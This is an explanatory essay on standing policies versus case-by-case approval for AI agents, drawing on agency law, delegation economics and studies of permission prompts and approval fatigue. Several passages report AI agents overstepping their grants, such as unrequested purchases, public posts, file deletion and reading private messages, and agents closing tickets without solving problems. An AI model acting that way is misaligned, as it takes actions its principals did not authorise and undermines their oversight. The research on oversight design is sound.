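# Standing instructions and pre-authorized policies as substitutes for case-by-case consultation

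## What it means to instruct an agent in advance

A standing instruction covers a class of future actions rather than a single one. For example, a shop owner might tell the manager to reorder stock whenever it runs low, up to a certain sum. Companies run their purchasing this way, armies tell soldiers in advance when they may fire, and patients write down which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak. Standing instructions now matter for AI agents too. These are programs in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and repeats until the task is finished. Agents send emails, move files, change code and place orders for the people who use them, so somebody has to decide which of these things they may do without asking.

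The terms "principal" and "agent" come from the law of agency. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees to have another, the agent, act for them and under their control, and the agent accepts the role. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, apply the terms to AI and define the principal as the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. An agent may have several principals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts as Claude's principals the company itself, the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, show that technical ideas of an agent match only some of the legal ones. Here, "agent" means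 any human or machine that acts for a principal, and "AI agent" means only a machine.

Consultation is a specific kind of question in which the agent asks the principal to decide a particular action before the agent takes it. An agent that asks which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means needs information, while one that asks whether it may permanently delete the file is requesting permission, which it may need even when it knows all the facts. This distinction comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI models check with their users.

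A standing policy replaces case-by-case requests for approval with rules, budgets and grants of authority set in advance. A grant of authority is the set of actions the agent may take without asking. A policy can be very short. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants created one by picking a setting (do it automatically, ask me first, never) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and looking at private information.

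Value inference means working out what the principal would want, or what matters to them, when their instructions leave it open. Human agents do this routinely, and judges expect them to. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a set of teaching materials, quotes the Restatement's rule that an agent's authority includes acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In its example, a driver who has to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account without being told to, but not a gaming system for the journey.

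### Why asking every time breaks down

Consultation lets the principal see the actual case, including the price and recipient, so nobody has to guess what they would have said. This works well enough with a human assistant who asks twice a day, but an AI agent asks far more often.

The best figures come from programming. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day through permission prompts, and they approve 97% of the prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced the text of one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous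 commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

These numbers call for some caution because Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live system may do better. The drop over a session looks like fatigue, but the testers who rushed through fifty prompts may have been careless from the start. Even if the true catch rate were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still get through.

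Researchers call this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines two guards watching over AI agents, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. It argues that the second guard gives the worse result, because each question uses up attention that the reviewer needs for the next. If so, there is a point short of referring every action beyond which more questions make oversight less safe.

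Even an attentive principal often cannot tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, actions went through on automatic approval, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. The difficulty grows when several agents work together because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the reasoning behind a decision is spread over many exchanges and no single log contains all of it.

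People push back when they can follow what they are being asked to approve. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they at least suggest that users are reading the plans.

Sometimes nobody is available for an agent to consult. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a company working on self-driving vehicles, has research agents work overnight and hand back finished code for review by morning. An agent that stopped at 2 a.m. to ask a question would lose the rest of the night's working time. A person in charge of fifty agents is also mostly unavailable to each of them, since attending to one means neglecting the other forty-nine. Management scholars use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can handle. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*,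 Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat the equivalent number for AI agents, how many a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, as something researchers still have to establish.

### Deciding once for many cases

A standing policy is the obvious substitute for case-by-case consultation. The principal decides once, at a time of their own choosing, and that decision covers many later actions. Under the Restatement, a principal may consent in advance to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, and may consent either to a specific act or to a specified type of act. Consent to a type of act covers only acts that "could reasonably be expected to occur in the ordinary course" of the relationship.

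Reid and colleagues recommend that an automated policy handle AI actions that are low-risk and reversible, and that people handle those that are irreversible, high-impact or new. They also point to an existing purchasing system in which software agents from a company called Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits set in advance. For now, people negotiate on the suppliers' side.

There is also good evidence that AI models can follow a written rule. Pochampally gave three models cases in which a written policy determined the right decision, and they scored between 97.3% and 100% on a measure that gives equal weight to each kind of correct answer. The same models did much worse when the user's instruction left the extent of the delegation unclear, which Pochampally calls the common case in practice. Together, these results give principals good reason to put their policies in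 writing.

Whether people write the right instructions is less certain. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules, such as one that allows anything run through Python, are so broad that they permit almost everything. People who write rules to avoid the prompts may end up placing very few limits on the agent.

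### What goes into a policy

Suppose a small firm has an AI agent that buys its supplies. The owner has told it that it may spend up to $500 an order and $5,000 a month with approved suppliers, may not sign contracts, and must ask about anything else. Most standing policies, for machines or people, draw on the same six parts, and this one has four of them.

| Part | What it does | The firm's version |
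|---|---|---|
| Permission | Names actions the agent may take unasked | Orders of up to $500 with approved suppliers |
| Prohibition | Rules an action out, however useful it may look | No signing of contracts |
| Running limit | Caps the total over many actions | $5,000 a month |
| Trigger for asking | Sends a matter back to the principal | Anything else |
| Statement of purpose | Tells the agent what the other parts are for | None |
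| Fallback | Prescribes what to do when no rule fits and nobody can be asked | None |

The running limit stops orders that the permission would allow. Ten orders of $500 each pass the test for a single order, and an eleventh would too, so only a count kept across the month stops it.

The two empty cells are easy to overlook until something happens. Suppose an approved supplier doubles the price of toner, and the usual order now comes to $480. The agent is allowed to place the order, but whether it should depends on why the owner wanted an agent. A line about keeping the office supplied at a sensible price would have given the agent grounds to hold off and ask. Or suppose the printer breaks while the owner is on a long flight, and a replacement costs $620. The agent must ask for approval, but gets no answer, and the firm hasn't decided what should happen then. Some designs for business software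 provide for this. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a request can be approved, refused or time out, and the organisation chooses beforehand whether a timeout stops the action or puts it on hold.

Under "Ask about anything else", the agent will refer unforeseen cases to the owner only if it recognises them as "anything else", and the wording helps less with this than it appears to. Every purchase is legally a contract, so an agent that applied the prohibition on contracts literally could buy nothing. The owner presumably meant something narrower, such as leases, subscriptions and other lasting commitments. The agent would still have to decide whether a $40-a-month software licence from an approved supplier is an order or a contract, and whether a $900 machine that the supplier will sell as two $450 parts counts as one order or two.

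Human agents face the same issue. A problem in Open Casebook concerns a photographer's business manager, who has authority to endorse and deposit checks from publishers and believes that this authority goes no further. A check arrives with a printed notice on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. The manager's instructions plainly cover depositing the check, and students have to decide whether those instructions also cover giving up the photographer's claims.

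### Following instructions and learning values

Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want, distinguish two aims. Intent alignment means that an AI tries to do what its principal wants it to do, as Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who uses the term for his own work, put it on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent that orders the wrong paper because it misread the owner's note is still intent aligned, since it was trying to do what the owner wanted. Value alignment means that an AI acts on the right values itself, whatever anyone has told it. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists it as the last of four levels, after alignment with instructions, intentions and preferences, and holds that it requires an AI to tell right from wrong. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) also treats values as moral judgments, distinct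 from preferences. If the firm's owner would happily buy from a supplier that cheats its workers, an intent-aligned agent places the order, while a value-aligned one might refuse.

A standing policy appears to need less than either, because the agent has a text and follows it. That would be a large advantage, because learning what people value is hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that human behaviour gives only incomplete evidence of the intentions and values behind it. Seth Herd made a similar case in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, arguing that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) avoid the hard problem of specifying human values precisely if they make instruction-following the central goal. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following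 as an alignment target*, Herd still considers instruction-following the easier goal but is less confident that it is easy, and a commenter doubts that anyone can avoid the problem of values this way.

Herd's proposal, also called "do what I mean and check", lets an agent ask what its principal meant, so the agent does not have to guess well. A standing policy lacks this check because its purpose is to avoid the need to ask. Developers already rely on their models to supply what an instruction leaves out. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes the company's rules for its models' behaviour, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world effects.

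So the firm's agent may need to know what the owner cares about when it has the two halves of a $900 machine in its basket and the owner is on a flight. If applying a policy takes that kind of knowledge, following instructions may be no easier than learning values. The question is whether a policy written in advance spares an agent from inferring values, or only postpones that inference until a situation arises that the policy does not settle because nobody foresaw it.

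## How much to settle in advance and how much freedom to give

The owner of the small firm could spend hours writing the purchasing agent a ten-page manual before it places its first order. A single line would take seconds, but the owner or the agent would then have to work out the rest order by order. Legal scholars and economists studied this choice long before there were AI agents, and some of their results reduce to simple arithmetic.

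### When a rule repays the effort of writing it

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares two ways of writing a law. A rule says in advance what is required, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves drivers to work out what it requires and a judge to decide afterwards whether they were right. Rules typically take more work to create but less to interpret and apply. Since lawmakers draft a rule once, while drivers and judges interpret a standard repeatedly, a rule is better when cases are frequent and alike.

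Like a standard, consultation leaves work to be done in each case, but the principal does it. Suppose the firm's owner needs 300 minutes to draft a purchasing rule and 2 minutes to answer the agent's question about an order. The rule breaks even after 150 orders. If the rule also adds a 1% chance per order of a mistake that takes 60 minutes to fix, those mistakes take an average of 0.6 minutes per order. The rule then saves only 1.4 minutes per order and breaks even after about 214 orders. The break-even number of orders is the drafting time divided by the net time saved per order, which is the consultation time avoided minus the expected time spent fixing added mistakes.

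For a busy agent, the added chance of a mistake matters far more than the time spent drafting the rule. Doubling the drafting time doubles the break-even point, but an agent placing fifty orders a day would still reach it in under two weeks. If the added chance of a mistake rises from 1% to 3%, the break-even point goes to 1,500 orders, and at one in thirty the rule never breaks even. A rule can also reduce mistakes, because tired owners make them too. If it lowered the chance of a mistake by one percentage point, it would break even after about 115 orders.

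The similarity of cases matters because a rule treats different cases the same way. The owner's $500 limit stops the agent from buying the $620 printer, which the owner would have approved at once, but allows the overpriced toner. Lawyers call such rules over- and underinclusive. More detail would help, but Kaplow points out that how detailed a rule is and when it is set are separate questions, so a rule the owner sets in advance can be one crude sentence or forty careful ones.

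An AI agent almost eliminates the time that people would need to interpret a standard. An owner can write "Keep the office supplied at a sensible price" in ten seconds, and the agent can interpret it in seconds too. The remaining risk is that the agent's idea of a sensible price differs from the owner's, which the owner discovers only when the order arrives. Standards therefore work well if the agent is good at inferring what the owner values.

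### Choosing the permitted set

Even an owner who writes rules has reason to leave the agent some freedom, because real policies can list only a limited number of contingencies. An agent with some freedom can respond to a difference between two orders that the policy has no room to mention. In theory, a long enough contract would make this freedom unnecessary. *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, by Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, starts from the standard result that delegation at best equals centralized decision making, and then studies contracts with this limit.

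Bengt Holmström formulated the question of how much freedom to give as a mathematical problem in work from 1977 and 1984, including *On The Theory of Delegation*. In his model, the agent knows the situation and the principal doesn't, and the agent would choose somewhat differently from the principal in the same situation. The principal cannot correct this with bonuses or fines, and can only choose a set of permitted actions from which the agent picks its favourite. Holmström proved that a best set exists. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterizes that set and shows that it is an unbroken range when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

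*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) works through the standard case. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one, so an error twice as large causes four times the loss. The agent always prefers an action that is higher than the right one by an amount *b*. For the firm, 0 is no order and 1 is an order of $1,000, so an agent with *b* = 0.1 would always like to order $100 more than the office needs.

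For any *b* up to 1/2, the best policy is a cap at 1 − *b* and complete freedom below it. With *b* = 0.1, the cap is $900. The agent reaches the cap whenever the office needs more than $800, and since needs between $800 and $1,000 average $900, a capped order is right on average. Below the cap, the agent over-orders by $100 every time and the owner accepts this. The owner can't fix this by subtracting $100 from each order, because an agent that expected this would ask for $100 more.

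The owner's expected loss has two parts. With probability 1 − 2*b* the agent gets exactly what it wants, and the owner loses *b*². In the remaining cases the agent chooses the cap, with errors spread evenly between −*b* and +*b*, which adds 2*b*³/3 to the expected loss. The total is *b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3. The expected loss would be *b*² with full freedom, and 1/12 (about 0.083) with a single fixed order of $500, whatever the agent's bias.

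| Arrangement | Loss when *b* = 0.1 | Loss when *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The agent chooses freely up to the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
| The principal fixes one action for all cases | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The principal hears the agent's report, then decides | at least 0.030 | at least 0.070 |

With a small bias, the cap adds little. Nearly all the benefit comes from letting the agent use what it knows, and a fixed order is almost ten times worse. With a bias of 0.3, full freedom is slightly worse than a fixed order, while a cap of $700 is much better than either. Once the bias *b* reaches 1/2, the cap is down to $500 and the agent always hits it, so the policy amounts to a fixed order.

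A fixed order can become the better choice at a lower level of bias if small needs are much more common than large ones. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) gives an example in which the likelihood of a need falls exponentially with its size, and the principal should fix one action once the agent's bias exceeds the scale of that distribution. An agent that pads each order by $100 does real harm when most orders should be for $50. The paper also shows that complete freedom is never the best choice for a biased agent.

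### What consultation has to beat

If the owner always finds the right amount when asked, asking removes the whole loss that remains under the best cap. Asking is therefore worth at most 0.0087 units of loss per order for the agent with the small bias, and 0.054 for the agent with the large one. Suppose that an order $100 off costs the firm $2 in storage or extra deliveries. Losses grow with the square of the error, so one unit of loss equals $200. The best cap then leaves a loss of $1.73 an order when the agent over-orders by $100, and $10.80 when it over-orders by $300. If each consultation takes two minutes of the owner's time, worth $3, the owner should let the agent with the small bias order under the cap without asking and have the other one ask.

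That calculation overstates the value of consultation if the owner can find the right amount only by asking the agent how much the office needs. An agent that wants larger orders has a reason to exaggerate, the owner has a reason to discount its reports, and the agent can expect the discount. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such an agent conveys only a rough range, and that the ranges get wider as the amounts get larger. Goltsman and colleagues prove that an owner who hears reports and stays free to decide loses at least *b*(1 − *b*)/3, even if a neutral mediator passes the messages. When *b* is 0.1, this is three times the loss from giving the agent full freedom.

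It is unclear how far this applies to AI agents. The result depends on the agent slanting its reports to get its way, and a purchasing agent that simply reports the stock count doesn't do that. An owner who can check the supply cupboard doesn't need the report. But many approval prompts leave people as dependent on the agent's account as they are in the model.

Holmström noticed that delegating authority amounts to asking the agent for information and promising to act on it in a particular way. This promise makes the capped grant better than the conversation, but it is hard to keep. If the owner knows that the agent pads orders by $100, the owner can infer from a $400 order that the office needs $300, and will be tempted to cut it. Alonso and Matouschek find in the 2004 paper that the cap works only if the principal has enough at stake in later dealings to resist making such cuts. A principal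 with less at stake does best with a short menu, like a dean who lets a department hire either two junior professors or one senior one and nothing in between. A standing policy that software carries out automatically makes the promise easier to keep, because the owner never sees the $400 order in time to cut it.

### Where an AI agent's bias comes from

When economists studied agents whose decisions diverge from their principals', they had in mind managers, who like big budgets and large staffs. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an AI agent has no interests of its own but that its decisions still diverge from the principal's. Nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them without solving the problem. The agent also acts on information the principal would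 have rejected, such as a vendor's sales page. The principal sees the results but not the reasoning behind them. Paying for good results, the usual remedy with managers, has no effect on an AI agent, so the principal must rely on monitoring and limits.

Of these sources of divergence, the incomplete objective most closely matches *b*, because it pushes every decision the same way. An agent whose instructions mention running out of paper but not the cost of storing it will over-order every week. A misleading sales page instead produces scattered errors, and a cap catches only the large ones.

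### Asking only about the exceptions

In practice most principals want to review some orders rather than all or none, and Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for how many. Let *a* be the share of actions the agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors spread because unreviewed actions build on earlier unreviewed ones, and β measures how fast. The cost per action is *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*), which is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*) when that value lies between 0 and 1.

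With β at 1.5 and harm at 30% of the review cost, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. If harm rises to 80% of the review cost, the share drops to 8%, and once harm exceeds the review cost, the principal should review everything. The drop is steep, so a principal who is unsure about *h* will be very unsure about the right share. The book acknowledges that nobody has measured *h* or β for a working agent, so the numbers illustrate only the shape of the trade-off. The formula also treats all actions as alike, so it can't show which ones to review.

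In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modeled how much front-line workers should handle themselves and how much they should refer to others. In his model, some problems occur more often than others, and learning to solve each kind takes effort. Front-line workers should therefore learn the common problems and pass the rest to a specialist, whose knowledge can serve many workers. Managers call this management by exception. When learning gets easier, workers solve more problems themselves, and when asking gets easier, they learn less and ask more. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg review the research that grew out of such models and report that early empirical work has confirmed many of their main implications, though that work studied organizations made up of people.

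A standing policy serves the same purpose as the workers' training. Suppose the firm places 1,000 orders a year: 600 for stationery, 250 for toner, 120 for cleaning materials, and 30 for ten other kinds of goods, three orders each. A clause takes an hour to write and saves two minutes each time it applies, so it has to apply thirty times to save as much time as it took to write. The clauses on stationery, toner and cleaning materials do that within a few months and cover 97% of orders. A clause on office chairs, which are ordered three times a year, would take ten years. The owner should write the first three clauses and tell the agent to ask about everything else.

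Referring fewer questions saves the owner a lot of time. An owner who can spend two hours a day on questions that take two minutes each can answer sixty. If each agent handles 100 tasks a day and refers 20% of them, the owner can supervise three agents. At 5%, the owner can supervise twelve, and at 1%, sixty.

However, a clause forbidding the agent to sign a five-year lease may be worth an hour's drafting even if it applies only once in a decade, because the mistake it prevents is so expensive. Garicano's workers also know when a problem is beyond them, whereas an AI agent may mistake an exception for a routine order and never tell the owner.

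### Unknown odds and unknown bias

The delegation models give neat answers because they assume the principal knows a lot. The owner hasn't seen today's order, but knows that the right amount is between $0 and $1,000 and how likely each amount is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the assumption that the principal knows how likely each situation is. The best policy then guarantees the agent a set of default actions and randomly decides how much more freedom to give it. In the standard case, by contrast, Goltsman and colleagues prove that randomness never helps. The principal in the 2026 paper still knows the range of possible situations, so the result doesn't cover situations nobody listed.

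This also assumes that the owner knows *b*, which is unlikely if they installed the agent last week. A wrong guess in either direction can increase the loss. If the owner sets the cap at $900 and the agent over-orders by $300, the loss is 0.063 instead of 0.054. If the owner sets it at $700 and the agent over-orders by only $100, the loss is 0.015, which is worse than having no cap. A cap also doesn't help with an agent that orders too little, which needs a minimum instead.

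With AI, the principal may be uncertain about more than the size of the agent's bias. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), the designer doesn't know whether the AI wants to help or to do harm, and limits both its freedom and the information it receives to bound the damage. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats the agent's values and abilities as uncertain. It finds that a principal should hand over every kind of decision only to an agent with near-perfect alignment, but that for a particular set of problems, a capable agent with somewhat different values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned but less capable one. This supports narrow grants of authority, which require much less alignment than a general grant does.

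The delegation model's most important assumption for standing policies is that the "situation" the agent observes is the action the principal would want. The agent knows exactly how much the owner would order and then adds $100. A real agent can count the toner cartridges, but it has to infer how much the owner minds running out, or paying for storage. If its guesses about the right amount have errors with a standard deviation of *s* and aren't systematically too high or too low, the expected loss from full freedom is *b*² + *s*² instead of *b*². An agent that over-orders by $100 then does better than a fixed order of $500 only if its guesses are typically within about $270 of what the owner wants. The case for giving an agent freedom therefore depends on the agent already being fairly good at inferring what the owner values.

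## The gap between the rules people state and the decisions they make case by case

People often can't write a rule that matches what they want, although the calculations about delegation were based on the assumption that the firm's owner can. They sincerely endorse a rule and then reject what it requires when they see an actual case, so an agent that follows its written policy perfectly can still do things its principal dislikes.

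Public opinion on three-strikes laws, which send people to prison for life on their third felony conviction, shows this gap. In the 1990s, American policymakers who wanted such laws often cited polls showing broad public support. *Assessing Public Support for Three-Strikes-and-You're-Out Laws* (Applegate, Cullen and colleagues, 1996) tested that support with a mail survey of 400 randomly chosen residents of Hamilton County, Ohio, of whom 237 replied. Support was high when the survey asked one broad question about the laws but dropped steeply when it described specific situations they would cover. Respondents were also willing to make exceptions. The paper concluded that people would back a narrower law, limited to the most serious offenders and applied flexibly.

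The 163 people who didn't reply may have had different views on crime, but there is no obvious reason why the gap would be smaller among them. Someone answering the broad question probably pictures a violent career criminal, while the law covers many other people. The firm's owner can make the same mistake with a rule like "Never buy from a supplier we haven't used before". The owner is thinking of scams, but the agent also applies the rule when the usual supplier runs out of toner and a well-known chain has it in stock.

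Experimental philosophers have found a similar split in moral judgment. Nichols and Knobe's *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007) explains determinism as the idea that every event inevitably follows from earlier conditions and the laws of nature. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that people tend to say determinism would undermine moral responsibility when they consider it in the abstract, but tend to say the two are compatible when they consider a particular person who has done something wrong.

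Legal training doesn't remove the effect. In *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (2020), lay people and professional judges sometimes answered a question one way in the abstract and the opposite way in a concrete case. Empathy played a larger part in the concrete decisions. The experiments were run in Brazil, where judges may be unusually inclined to decide by the particulars of a case, so Bystranowski and Rodríguez Hannikainen compared two countries in *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?* They found no significant differences between them, even among legal professionals, and concluded that the effect is robust in law.

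Concrete detail made the Ohio respondents more lenient, but it makes people more willing to hold someone responsible for wrongdoing in a hypothetical deterministic world. Because the effect can go in either direction, an owner can't correct for the gap by making every rule a little looser or a little stricter.

### What happens when people write rules for an agent

The Ohio respondents judged a law that other people had written, while Ting Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested rules that people set for their own AI assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, an airport trip and travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge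 pass, posting publicly about the trip, permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or denied each action. A second group worked with an AI reviewer that let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") in advance for each of the four categories of action.

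| | Approve everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that the user approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt in control.

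The standing rules had little effect because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions that this group faced, 148 ran, including 133 that participants had approved when the assistant asked.

It is harder to explain why the people with standing rules approved so many prompts. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were probably more open to such actions. But this can't explain why, counting actions that never reached a prompt, 60% of overreach actions in this group ran, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Fatigue is an unlikely cause because the people with standing rules saw fewer prompts. Sixteen of the 35 had even chosen "ask" for all four categories, which gave them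 almost the same job as the other group. Having just set the rules may have made them feel that the careful part was over, but the experiment can't show this.

The private information category is the clearest missed opportunity. No task that day required the assistant to read bank transactions or private messages, so a "never" rule would have stopped both actions without hindering any task. Ten participants chose that rule. Another 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. They couldn't have known in advance that the assistant wouldn't need this access, and keeping the option open must have seemed prudent.

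Before the simulated day, Yan had also asked every participant about two examples from each category. The people who went on to write rules answered the two examples differently in 66 of 140 cases. These differences weren't necessarily inconsistent, because in three of the four categories the user had requested only one of the two actions. For example, the examples about money were a small fee necessary for something the user had asked for and an optional extra the assistant decided to buy. A participant could reasonably allow the fee and forbid the extra, but a single rule about "spending money" can't do both. When writing the rule, the participant chose "ask" in 53 of the 66 cases.

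But crude categories explain only part of the gap. In 22 cases, participants gave the same firm answer to both examples, either "allow" twice or "never" twice. They chose the matching rule in only 11 of these cases, and chose "ask" in 10. People seem reluctant to commit to a rule even when they have a clear preference about every example they've seen.

The study has several weaknesses. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and it took only about 11 minutes. Yan added 19 of the 35 people with standing rules later, without random assignment, though the result was slightly stronger among the participants who joined before that (25.0 points less blocking than approving everything). The three designs also differ in when people decide and how much each decision covers, among other things, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Narrower categories might have led to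 fewer "ask" rules. Firm rules were few, and the "never" rules among them blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

A firm rule also has to apply to the right tools. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to read the name and description of each tool available to an agent and label what the tool can do, so that a rule about deleting applies to every tool that deletes. In a simulation on 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the program referred low-confidence labels to the user, the missed share fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model had assigned the wrong labels with high confidence.

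The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, so the program can't tell a harmless use of a versatile tool from a dangerous one. These errors didn't affect the main experiment, because Yan assigned each of the 18 actions to a category by hand. Real standing rules would probably have blocked somewhat less.

### Learning from choices instead

If people are bad at writing rules, an agent might do better by studying what they choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between pairs of gambles, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 more similar choices. With no information about the participant, the AI predicted 65% of the later choices. It predicted 71% with the written instructions and 74% with the 13 earlier choices. Two earlier choices were enough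 to match the accuracy of the instructions, provided the researchers picked informative ones.

Participants' earlier choices predicted their later ones only slightly better than their written instructions did. Ellis and Huang also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each participant's 13 choices and write the instructions. A second AI that followed these instructions predicted 73% of later choices, about as many as an AI that saw the choices themselves. A written rule can therefore capture nearly everything an AI can learn from the choices, but some of that information is lost when people write the rule themselves. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. The choice of AI also mattered, since instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants' own.

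People are also poor judges of which method suits them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, and written instructions for 28%. When participants had to pick a method, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people which personal data an AI assistant could share with tools such as a tax program or a travel booking service. People could set a permanent rule (always share or never share) or decide for that occasion only, and about 55% of answers were for that occasion only. The researchers then built a predictor that uses a person's past decisions, their background and the decisions of similar people. It matched 85.1% of the test answers overall, and 94.4% for the 25.9% of requests where it was highly confident.

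Without past decisions, the predictor's accuracy fell to 66.9%. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always share" and "never share" answers, and 69% of those were "always share", so a program that shared everything would have done slightly better. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised accuracy to 77.7%. Even with the full history, the predictor would have shared about 15% of the data that people had said never to share. The test also left out all cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

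Past choices also contain mistakes. When people wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A predictor that learned from such decisions would repeat the error. It would also predict poorly for people whose choices vary a lot between areas of life. Accuracy was 49% for one user who shared freely on travel and health but refused on finance and shopping.

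### When the rule and the case disagree

An agent that has both written instructions and a record of past choices will sometimes find that they conflict, and models differ in which they follow. When Ellis and Huang gave an AI both kinds of information and the two pointed to different gambles, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If an owner doesn't specify which should take priority, the decision will therefore depend on which model they use.

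The argument for the rule is that people are calm when they write it but may not be when they decide a case. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. Philosophers call binding oneself in advance like this precommitment, and it might have helped Yan's participants. In 56 instances, a participant who had earlier answered "never" to an example later had to decide on a matching overreach action, and in 24 of them the participant approved it.

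Agents can add to the pressure on the owner without anyone intending it. An agent asks for approval at a moment that suits its task, and it writes the description of the request. By then it has often done most of the preparation, so refusing seems wasteful. If a seller's website shows that the price expires in ten minutes, the owner has even less time to think. An "ask" rule doesn't protect against this pressure because it leaves the whole decision to that moment, and a "never" rule that the owner can override with one click protects only a little more.

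The argument for favoring a case-by-case decision over the stated rule is that the owner knows the facts by then. When the owner set the $500 limit, the printer hadn't broken and nobody knew that a replacement would cost $620. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares AI models to judges, quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who named "our relative ignorance of fact" as the first of two handicaps in legislating for the future. Supporters of a three-strikes law who recoil from a sentence it imposes have usually learned something about what the law does, and it would be strange to hold them to their earlier opinion. Patients' wishes about treatment can also change once they are ill, which makes it hard to say whether a doctor should follow their earlier or current wishes.

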